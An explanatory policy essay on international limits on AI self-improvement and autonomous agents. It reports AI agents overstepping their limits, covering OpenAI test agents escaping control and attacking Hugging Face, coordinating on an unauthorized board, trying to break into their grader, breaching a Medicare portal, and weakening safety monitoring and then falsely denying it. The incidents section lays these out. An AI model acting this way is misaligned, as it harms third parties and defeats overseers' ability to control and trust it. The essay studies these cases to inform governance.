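If people still do 20% of the work (*h*) and AI does the rest 10 times as fast (*k*), research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast. Removing people from the process removes this limit, though experiments still take time and chips.

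Each generation of AI could then speed up the development of the next. If the first AI-built generation took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, five generations would take about 17 months instead of 30, and the total would stay under 20 months however many more followed. But if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, each generation will take longer than the last. Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about which of these is closer to the truth.

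The other fear is that automating AI research would weaken human oversight. A person who has to approve each change may notice that one makes no sense, or that the new model behaves differently when it detects a test. Without people in the loop, a model with unintended goals could train a successor with the same goals, and people would have to judge the finished system without having followed its development.

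Faster research would also weaken a cap on training compute. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become 36-fold, and developers could do ten times as much with the compute allowed under a fixed cap after about eight months instead of 15. If the pace doubled every year, efficiency would rise sixfold in the first year, 36-fold in the second and 1,296-fold in the third, or about 280,000-fold in all. Some obstacle would probably slow progress before that point, but only long after the cap had stopped restraining anyone.

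### How far automation has gone

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluation group had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

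The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

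*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Besides training compute, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

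$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Once growth in research compute is counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for limiting research compute. But if Anthropic assigned more chips to research because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was also indirectly responsible for some of the acceleration attributed to compute.

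Even on the lower estimate, AI must be helping researchers a great deal, as Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. New methods in turn depend on labor and experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must effectively be working four to nine times as fast. They have also used up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

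Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which agrees with Cotra's estimate but adds only limited support for it. A May review by METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR also noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

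Tests of AI without human colleagues give more mixed results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate agent did the coding in every run. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. For comparison, 24 human experts tried the tasks, at least two per task, and only the best human attempt on each task counted.

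Of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best experts to reach the same score, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration.

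Models are weaker at coming up with ideas and judging them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A good idea that no human published counts against a model in this test, so the results may understate what the models can do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance.

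These results are compatible, since AI can greatly speed up a laboratory where people supply the main ideas even if it can't yet run the laboratory itself. TasteVal gave the models a fixed problem, whereas *IdeaTaste* left them to decide what to work on. The evidence suggests that AI writes code and runs experiments very well and chooses experiments well within a given problem, but can't yet carry out the whole research process without people.

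Treaty drafters should expect such measurements to go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's November 20 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that public models are getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

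### Banning the loop or slowing it down

A ban on the closed loop alone would be the easiest restriction to accept, because nobody can yet run such a loop and so no one would have to stop anything. It could still be worth signing, since it would be harder to negotiate once someone had a working loop. But it would not address the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where people remain involved. METR's May review criticized the company's risk report for missing this danger, since AI can speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

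The ban would also be easy to evade. A company could employ one person to press a button whenever the agents were ready to continue. A treaty could instead require people to make certain decisions, but its drafters would have to choose those decisions carefully. If agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and each proper review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy 21 people full-time. A large company could afford to hire them, but tired reviewers would probably approve whatever the agents recommended.

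It seems better to require fewer but more consequential decisions. A person might have to approve every new method that goes into a large training run, and explain in writing how it works and why the company wants it. Agents could still search for methods at any speed, but the time people need to understand the results would limit how quickly those methods reached a frontier model.

A treaty could also set a trigger, with stricter rules once AI had sped up research by a given amount. Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind, which applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk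 from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two rival governments would almost certainly disagree about whether a trigger had been met, given that a company and the evaluators it invited can disagree.

A limit on the speed of AI progress avoids the need to identify when the loop of AI improving AI closes. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a clearly less cautious competitor. That exception makes sense for a company acting alone, but it would ruin a treaty between the United States and China, because either could call the other less cautious and abandon the limit.

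MIRI's draft treaty has the broadest restrictions. It covers research into better ways of training frontier models, whether by people or machines, and research that would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would not need to determine whether a person or an AI agent came up with an idea, but they would have to monitor human researchers as well as data centers and decide which mathematics and computer science the restrictions cover. The draft would also slow algorithmic progress the most, and a cap on training compute will not last unless that progress slows.

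### Amodei's waiting period

The proposal with the most political support is probably the waiting period in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

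Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which covers each model that advances the frontier. It forbids only research to make future models more capable, so the company may still use the new model for safety research during the wait. Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate a self-improving AI from extreme capability. Six waits would then delay extreme capability by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

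A waiting period before researchers can use a new frontier model wouldn't stop AI research, because they could keep using the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, in which 60-day waits delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits delay it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the waiting period applies to every new frontier model, but each wait delays progress by far less than its length because the previous model is only slightly behind.

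The length of the wait matters more as research speeds up. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers one model behind for a third of the time. If it produces one every month, they are always about two models behind. This supports Amodei's analogy, because the restraint grows when it is most needed. Still, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is well short of that.

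Separately, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The direct delay to progress is probably much shorter than six weeks.

A delay of this kind stops only the training run. If smaller experiments continue, the postponed run can use better methods. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 10% faster (an invented figure), six weeks without it would set research back by about four days (0.10 × 42). The delay also happens only once and at one company, whereas Gould and Bostock's waits recur until superintelligence arrives.

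Amodei says the delay also helped Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. A treaty could call for similar pauses to allow such work, but its drafters should not expect them to slow AI much.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The United States leads China by much less than that, so it could not slow down for long enough by itself. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

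### What an application-focused state would lose

A coding agent that maintains a bank's software can also write training code for a frontier laboratory. If a treaty restricted the agent itself, the bank would lose it too, and the present uses lost (*P*) would be large. China's AI Plus targets depend on such agents. The treaty therefore has to restrict agents by task (research to improve general-purpose models) and by place (such as companies that train models above a certain size). The logs that Dean and Larsen propose for research compute would help apply this rule, because they record which agents started each job.

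Under such a rule, a factory could use a new model on the day of its release while the laboratory that built it was still waiting. *P* would be close to zero, and nearly all the cost would come from slower upgrades (*F*) and inspection (*I*).

Forgoing the upgrades could still be a substantial loss. In the earlier invented example, the application-focused state lost 4.3% from halving its research compute, and the loss was limited because it could use the freed chips to serve customers. A ban on AI assistance makes each research chip less productive without freeing any chips.

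| Fall in what each research chip achieves | Loss to the application-focused state | Loss to the frontier-focused state |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 36.3% |

A waiting period might resemble the 5% case. A ban on all AI help in frontier laboratories would be at least as severe as the 50% case if Cotra is roughly right about how much researchers rely on it. The application-focused state loses much less than its rival in both cases, but a 12.9% loss is large for a clause that is not meant to affect applications.

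How much China would lose from such restrictions depends on how much its developers already use AI to build models, and there is little public evidence of this. No Chinese developer seems to have undergone an assessment like METR's. Engineers at Moonshot and Alibaba work on models that can write code, so they probably use them in their research. Distillation is a cruder form of AI assistance. Heavy use of AI in research could explain why China's lag has shrunk to a few months, but copying American methods would explain it equally well.

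A stronger reason to expect Beijing to care is that Chinese laboratories are short of chips. AI that only writes code faster helps them less when experiments are already waiting for free machines, but AI that chooses better experiments partly makes up for the chips they can't buy. With an assistant as efficient as Opus 5.5 was in TasteVal, a laboratory could learn as much from 100 chips as an expert would from 230. Amodei wants coordination with China while keeping export controls. Under that approach, Washington would be asking Beijing to give up a substitute for the chips it still couldn't buy.

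Waiting periods could also be unfair to companies that release models often. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. With a 90-day wait after each model, its researchers would almost always be working with the previous one. A company with fewer, larger releases would lose less. If the rule covered only models that advance the world's frontier, as Anthropic's wording might suggest, Chinese models would be exempt for as long as they remained behind. Chinese laboratories could also rent a new American model and use it for research while its maker was still waiting. To prevent that, the wait would have to cover every frontier laboratory that uses the model, including foreign ones.

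Inspection may be the largest burden. To know whether an agent chose an experiment, inspectors would need to read its instructions, its plans and the results, which together reveal a laboratory's best ideas. Although METR was not a commercial rival, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report to avoid helping other developers. Neither government is likely to show such evidence to the other's inspectors. A waiting period needs less intrusive checks, because inspectors mainly have to confirm which model the research agents are using and when its training ended.

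### Three borderline cases

Suppose an AI agent in a car factory tunes a vision model that finds scratches in paint. It tries different settings, retrains the model each time, and installs the best version without asking anyone. A ban on AI improving AI without human involvement, read literally, would forbid this. But the improved vision model can't help the agent do better research, so the process isn't recursive and the danger is negligible.

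A compute threshold might seem a simple way to exempt the factory. If its vision model has 100 million parameters and makes ten passes over a million photographs, each divided into 200 patches, one training run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A hundred runs take 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of training begins under MIRI's draft.

Experiments on new training methods can use as little compute as a factory's tuning of a narrow model. By the draft's hardware figures, the 40 chip-hours allowed for a TasteVal run are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. No compute threshold on individual projects can separate factory tuning from AI research, so the exemption has to depend on what the agent is improving. Tuning a narrow model for one job should be allowed, while improving a general-purpose model or a method for training one should fall under the rule.

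An agent that improves a chip kernel is harder to classify. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip. If this operation takes 60% of a model's running time and the agent makes it 20% faster, the whole model runs about 11% faster. That makes a hospital's AI service cheaper to run, but it also lets a laboratory train models 11% faster.

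There are good reasons to allow work on faster kernels. They do not loosen a cap stated in FLOP, since the number of operations stays the same. The gains are also limited, because no kernel can exceed the chip's top speed. A kernel that already runs at half that speed can become at most twice as fast. China would value the work highly as its developers move to Huawei's chips. The main drawback is that faster kernels would allow somewhat more experiments under a research compute limit measured in chip-hours, but negotiators could offset this by lowering the limit.

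The third agent designs a new training method. This is the work that could weaken a compute cap and lead to recursive self-improvement, and the gains have no obvious limit. The possible restrictions differ greatly in how they treat it.

| Restriction | Would it stop an agent from designing a new training method? |
|---|---|
| Ban on the closed loop | Only if no person takes part |
| 60-day waiting period | No, if the agent uses an older model |
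| Human approval of methods for large runs | No, but a person must approve and explain the method before a large run uses it |
| MIRI's research restrictions | Yes, and people may not do the work either |

The agent could do its early work almost anywhere, since a TasteVal-sized project would take 16 H100 chips less than three hours. Inspectors could not watch every university and software company with that much hardware. They could more easily check large training runs, where a new method has its greatest effect. Requiring human approval at that point would leave China's factory agents and kernel work unrestricted, and its laboratories could still use AI to search for better methods. But the laboratories would have to disclose those methods, and an inspector who understood a method well enough to judge it would also know how to copy it.

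## Limits on autonomous agents

A limit on agents restricts services that people already use, unlike limits on how developers build models. A broad limit would deny China much of what it most wants from AI.

### Agents in China's economy

Chinese companies put agents into phones early. ByteDance and ZTE launched a phone whose Doubao assistant can operate apps on its own, and phones of this kind can order food, buy concert tickets and arrange travel, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. These phones have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat. Huawei is building a system in which the phone's agent works with app makers' agents, and Alibaba is adding agents to its shopping and other consumer services. Agents also operate vehicles and robots. Baidu's Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony.ai run robotaxis. Delivery vehicles and drones are becoming common in Shenzhen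 and Shanghai, and several firms are racing to build thousands of humanoid robots.

Businesses are adopting agents too. *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), by the government research academy CAICT and the security firm 360, describes company agents turning from aids into the core of the business, with cases from finance, government, industry, education and healthcare. A guide from the Chinese AI industry alliance AIIA (2026) describes pilots of OpenClaw in banks, factories and government offices. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model run commands on a computer, open its files and control its browser. Both publications come from bodies that promote the industry, so they are better evidence of what officials and companies want than of how many factories already use agents.

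The government seems clearly to want industry to adopt AI. In January 2026, eight agencies published a plan for AI in factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026). In July, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry told a Beijing congress that agents, together with computing power and data, were the key to remaking the real economy (Wang and Zhang, 2026).

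### What China already restricts

China also has more rules and guidance on agents than its enthusiasm for them might suggest. The main text is a set of Implementation Opinions that the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued on May 8, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. The three agencies name 19 fields in which they want agents, including production scheduling, power dispatch, tendering and court paperwork, but they also set out several restrictions.

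- Developers should distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions the agent may make alone.
- Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over it, and the agent may not go beyond what they authorized.
- In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls.
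- In low-risk fields such as office work and entertainment, companies mostly assess themselves.

Much of the text tells officials to study a problem or develop a standard, so the restrictions are less definite than they sound. It doesn't specify, for instance, which purchases need a person's authorization. It also doesn't limit how long an agent may run or how many agents may work together, and it doesn't bar agents from copying themselves. The agencies actually want agents to have better long-term memory and to cooperate more.

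Technical standards and guidance supply some of the detail. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect in October 2025. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the first national standard for connecting agents, from June 2026, gives them digital identities. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 3.0, from September 2026, specifically covers agents and robots. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

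Companies have also signed two voluntary pacts. The July pact concerns personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the 20 founding organizations of a broader pact in November. Its eight measures include both stronger security and faster deployment in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

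Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can impose compute quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. This view could help a negotiator, since experts who rely on those four controls to keep agents safe have little reason to oppose a treaty that requires them.

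### Six parts of autonomy

A treaty that limited "autonomy" as a whole would be hard to write. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. A single scale is useful to a developer but too coarse for a treaty, because an agent that works unattended for a week may only be able to sort photographs, while another may have full control of a company's servers for one minute.

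A clause could limit the parts of an agent's autonomy separately. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles purchasing for an appliance factory. It monitors stock, asks suppliers for quotes, places about 300 orders a day averaging 8,000 yuan each, and pays the invoices.

| Part of autonomy | Broad limit | Narrow limit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of unsupervised work | A person approves every order | A person reviews the agent's log once per shift |
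| Permissions | No access to outside systems | Access to stock records, approved suppliers and one bank account |
| Acquiring money or compute | No spending | Fixed ceilings, and no new accounts, loans or rented servers |
| Copying itself | No second copy anywhere | Only the operator may start or move copies |
| Number acting together | No contact with other agents | Logged contact, and a ceiling on agents sharing one task |
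| Resistance to being stopped | Instant halt in all cases | A switch outside the agent's reach that brings it to a safe stop |

**Length of unsupervised work.** If approving an order takes three minutes, approving all 300 takes 15 hours a day, which is nearly two full-time buyers' work and probably much of what the factory hoped to save. Reviewing the log for 20 minutes in each of three shifts takes one hour a day and limits how long a mistake or a harmful plan can grow before anybody notices. Hours are a poor unit for such a limit, though, because agents keep getting faster, and next year's agent may do in one shift what now takes a week. A limit on the number of actions between reviews would last longer. It would also need to cover restarts, since an agent that keeps its memory can restart and continue the same work.

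**Permissions.** A factory's purchasing agent doesn't need to install software, adjust the machines or change its own access rights. Denying it these permissions involves only some setup and an occasional delay. If the only supplier of a part fails on a Sunday, the agent has to wait until someone approves a new one. The restrictions make the factory safer from ordinary mistakes and give an agent that goes wrong fewer ways to attack other systems. According to AIIA, Chinese pilots already use minimal permissions and isolated networks. However, software enforces the permissions, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may get around them.

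**Acquiring money or compute.** The danger is that an agent gets resources nobody allotted to it, for example by borrowing, trading or renting servers. An agent that had escaped its operators would need computers to run on, and probably money to pay for them, so limiting this ability greatly reduces the risk of losing control. The limit would cost the factory very little. The purchasing agent could still do its job under a ceiling of 3 million yuan a day, which is above the usual 2.4 million, whereas a ban on spending would end that job. A person could sign orders above 50,000 yuan. If 4% of orders are that large, signing them would take an hour a day at five minutes each.

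A ban on agents copying themselves is meant to prevent an agent from surviving shutdown by moving elsewhere. A factory that rents its model from a cloud company loses nothing under this ban, because the cloud company's software starts extra copies when demand is high and the agent never handles the model's weights. Open-weight models weaken the ban, because an agent that runs on one can download the same model onto any sufficiently large computer it can access, without copying its own weights. The ban therefore works only together with a limit on acquiring compute.

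**Number of agents acting together.** A factory's agent may negotiate with the agents of 200 suppliers. Banning contact between agents would undo Beijing's plans for an "intelligent internet", in which agents register, find each other and make payments. But large groups can attack many targets at once, and people soon lose track of what the agents tell each other. The number of possible pairs rises from 66 among 12 agents to 719,400 among 1,200. A limit of 50 agents per task would not affect most factories. Any such number is arbitrary, though, because one fast agent can do the work of ten slow ones, and a company can get around the limit by splitting a task in two. Logging every message would probably be more useful.

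**Resistance to being stopped.** Factory owners already want agents they can switch off, so the cost of this limit lies in making the stop safe. The purchasing agent may have ordered steel it has not yet paid for, and a robotaxi that halts instantly in fast traffic is a hazard. The switch should also work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cutting its access to the bank and the suppliers. An agent that accepts shutdown in every test may still resist later, so a separate switch is more reliable than training the agent to obey. Of these limits, this one most directly reduces the risk of losing control.

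In this example, the six narrow limits together take about two hours of staff time a day, compared with 15 hours for approving every order. The figures are invented, but the difference would be large for most agents that make many small, similar decisions. It would be smaller for an agent that makes a few unusual decisions, because a person would have to review most of them anyway.

### Aguirre's test and tool AI

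Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would regulate AI systems according to what they can do. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that combines three properties.

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so.
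- **Generality** is strong if the system can do many kinds of work, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system performs at the level of a human expert on the tasks it does best. A general system has to reach that level across a broad range of tasks.

People combine all three properties, so an AI system that also combines them could replace people or escape their control. Aguirre wants governments to restrict such systems and encourage "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties or remains under guaranteed human control. The proposed rules become stricter with each tier.

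| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Strong in all three, and above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban | Ban |

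A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. The bans in the last row would last until governments agreed internationally to lift them. Aguirre would add strict liability for systems with all three properties, so developers would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbor" and face only ordinary liability.

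The proposal seems well suited to an application-focused state. Aguirre argues that humanity would lose surprisingly little, and cites the economist Michael Webb's estimate that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth. Biologists and engineers would get better tools, and nobody would need AI to replace these workers. How much China would keep depends on how the test classifies particular products.

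A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and Aguirre uses it as an example of a system that would stay under existing regulation without extra liability. If it also drives as well as an expert, it is strong in two properties and needs registration, a safety case and audits. China could accept that easily, since it already regulates robotaxis. But the classification may not last, because reliable driving takes extensive knowledge of the world, as Aguirre acknowledges, and a manufacturer might supply that knowledge with a general-purpose model.

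A superhuman design tool is easier still. Aguirre gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of strong intelligence without generality or autonomy. Training it took about 1/100,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. A similar tool for turbine blades would face no restriction on training. On those three properties alone, a tool that designed viruses would be in the same tier even though it could help cause a pandemic, so Aguirre would move an expert virology system to a higher one. The exception is sensible, but it shows that the three properties mainly indicate the risk of losing control and do not reliably identify tools that are dangerous if misused.

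General coding agents are the difficult case. A good coding agent in late 2026 is autonomous, general and expert at many kinds of work, so its developer would have to guarantee an upper limit on its risk. Developers can't yet do this for systems based on large language models, so the rule would in practice ban these agents. But China's Implementation Opinions call for software agents that cover everything from requirements to testing.

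A developer could try to avoid the strictest tier by making the agent ask for approval at every step. Under Aguirre's definition, that isn't enough if users can easily remove the requirement. Users of an open-weight model can, and Aguirre assumes that people will remove any safeguard they can. The strictest tier would therefore include open releases of models such as Kimi K3, along with many products based on them.

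The purchasing agent has the same problem, because its job is narrow but the model doing it is probably general. Aguirre allows a developer to claim a safe harbor by showing that the expected harm is negligible. Narrow permissions, spending ceilings and an independent switch would be good evidence of that. On this reading, the six narrow limits would be the conditions under which a general model counts as a tool.

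China would lose a large share of its agents if governments applied the test to models, and much less if they applied it to finished products. But testing only finished products would leave the same model available to anyone who removed the limits. Aguirre concedes that the properties are hard to separate, and that an extremely capable and general system may always be easy to make autonomous.

### The incidents of 2026

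The worry that agents will exceed their instructions became harder to dismiss as theoretical in 2026. In July, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part over six days, while earlier accounts had assumed one or two. To get past a test of their hacking ability, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

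The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but it helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive to call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a competing AI company, but he also says that Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe incidents.

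OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one, from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two others, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

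In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

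| Incident | Narrow limits that would have applied |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Permissions, length of unsupervised work, number acting together |
| Medicare portal | Permissions |
| Weakened monitoring | Permissions, and a switch and monitor outside the agent's reach |
| Anthropic's security tests | Permissions |

A limit on agents may not prevent the incidents it covers. Nobody had permitted the agents to attack Hugging Face, so another rule against it would have changed little by itself. Regular human review looks more promising, because the attack lasted six days and left tens of thousands of messages that a reviewer might have noticed. Anthropic's incidents suggest the more ordinary remedy of having a second person check that a test environment is isolated.

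Aguirre's cap on computing speed would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 agents had run a model of Kimi K3's size at 100 tokens a second, together they would have used about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 1/4,000 of the cap. OpenAI's models may be larger and faster, but hardly by enough to reach the cap.

The incidents also weaken the view that quotas and permissions make fears of runaway agents unrealistic. Those controls work only if companies configure them correctly and agents can't get past them, and in 2026 both conditions sometimes failed at two of the best-funded laboratories in the world. These failures are a reason to strengthen the controls rather than rely on them as they are.

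OpenAI was running internal tests of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests. This is the most useful fact for an application-focused state, because a treaty could set strict rules for agents inside frontier laboratories without affecting factories or phone users. The rules could require isolated test systems, logged messages and daily human review. Testing at Chinese laboratories would be slower, but present uses lost (*P*) would stay near zero. China's current approach does not fully address this danger. The Implementation Opinions call for safety during research and development, but the strictness of their rules depends on the sector in which a company uses an agent, and an internal test has no such sector.

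### Whether anyone could check

The strongest objection to limits on agents is that one country could never verify another's compliance. An operator can change an agent's permissions in seconds without touching the chips or the model. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, agents combine low distinguishability with very high integration, which is the dead zone for arms control. To verify the purchasing agent's spending ceiling, an inspector would have to read a Chinese factory's order book, then do the same at thousands of other companies. Aguirre prefers limits on hardware for much the same reason, since software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change instantly.

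One reply is that many of these limits don't need foreign inspectors, because states want them anyway. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. One of Sheehan's examples is testing whether a model can deliberately evade its operator's control.

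China's rules support this reply, since Beijing wrote them without a treaty. Singapore also issued a framework for agents in January 2026, according to HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026). In April, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published recommendations that rate systems by their level of autonomy (*Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів*, 2026). Brookings reports that the United States has introduced standards for agents. An agent that overspends, leaks data or refuses to stop harms its own users first, so a government has good reason to prevent this at home.

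States have less reason to limit agents on their own where looser rules would give them an advantage. A government might strictly control shopping agents and still let its military hackers use large groups of agents, because most of the harm would fall abroad. Competing laboratories are similarly tempted to skip a daily review that slows their tests. Rules that states adopt for their own reasons may reduce the danger considerably, but a treaty that only repeated them would add little.

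An agreement could still add to domestic rules. It could require a government to warn others when an agent escapes or attacks a foreign system, which would have helped Australia. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September would suit such warnings, once they decide which incidents count. The agreement could also extend the narrow limits to the testing of agents inside laboratories. Relatively few companies run such tests on frontier models, mostly in large data centers, so checking the tests is far more practical than checking every factory.

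Amodei wants every frontier company to host outside evaluators, who could confirm that test systems are isolated and that people read the logs. China would presumably insist on Chinese evaluators for its own laboratories, and the United States would then have to decide how much to trust their reports.

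## Exemptions for civilian uses and the inspections they bring

A state that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals will ask for an exemption for them. Its treaty partners will then want inspections to confirm that work done under the exemption is civilian. These inspections can burden the state more than the limit they help enforce.

### Two ways to write an exemption

A treaty can list what it forbids and allow everything else, or it can forbid a broad activity and list what it allows. The choice matters most for new uses, which aren't on any list yet.

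If the terms list prohibited techniques, a company can adopt a new one at once, and a government that considers it dangerous has to persuade the other governments to add it to the list. If the terms list permitted techniques instead, the company has to wait until officials approve the new one.

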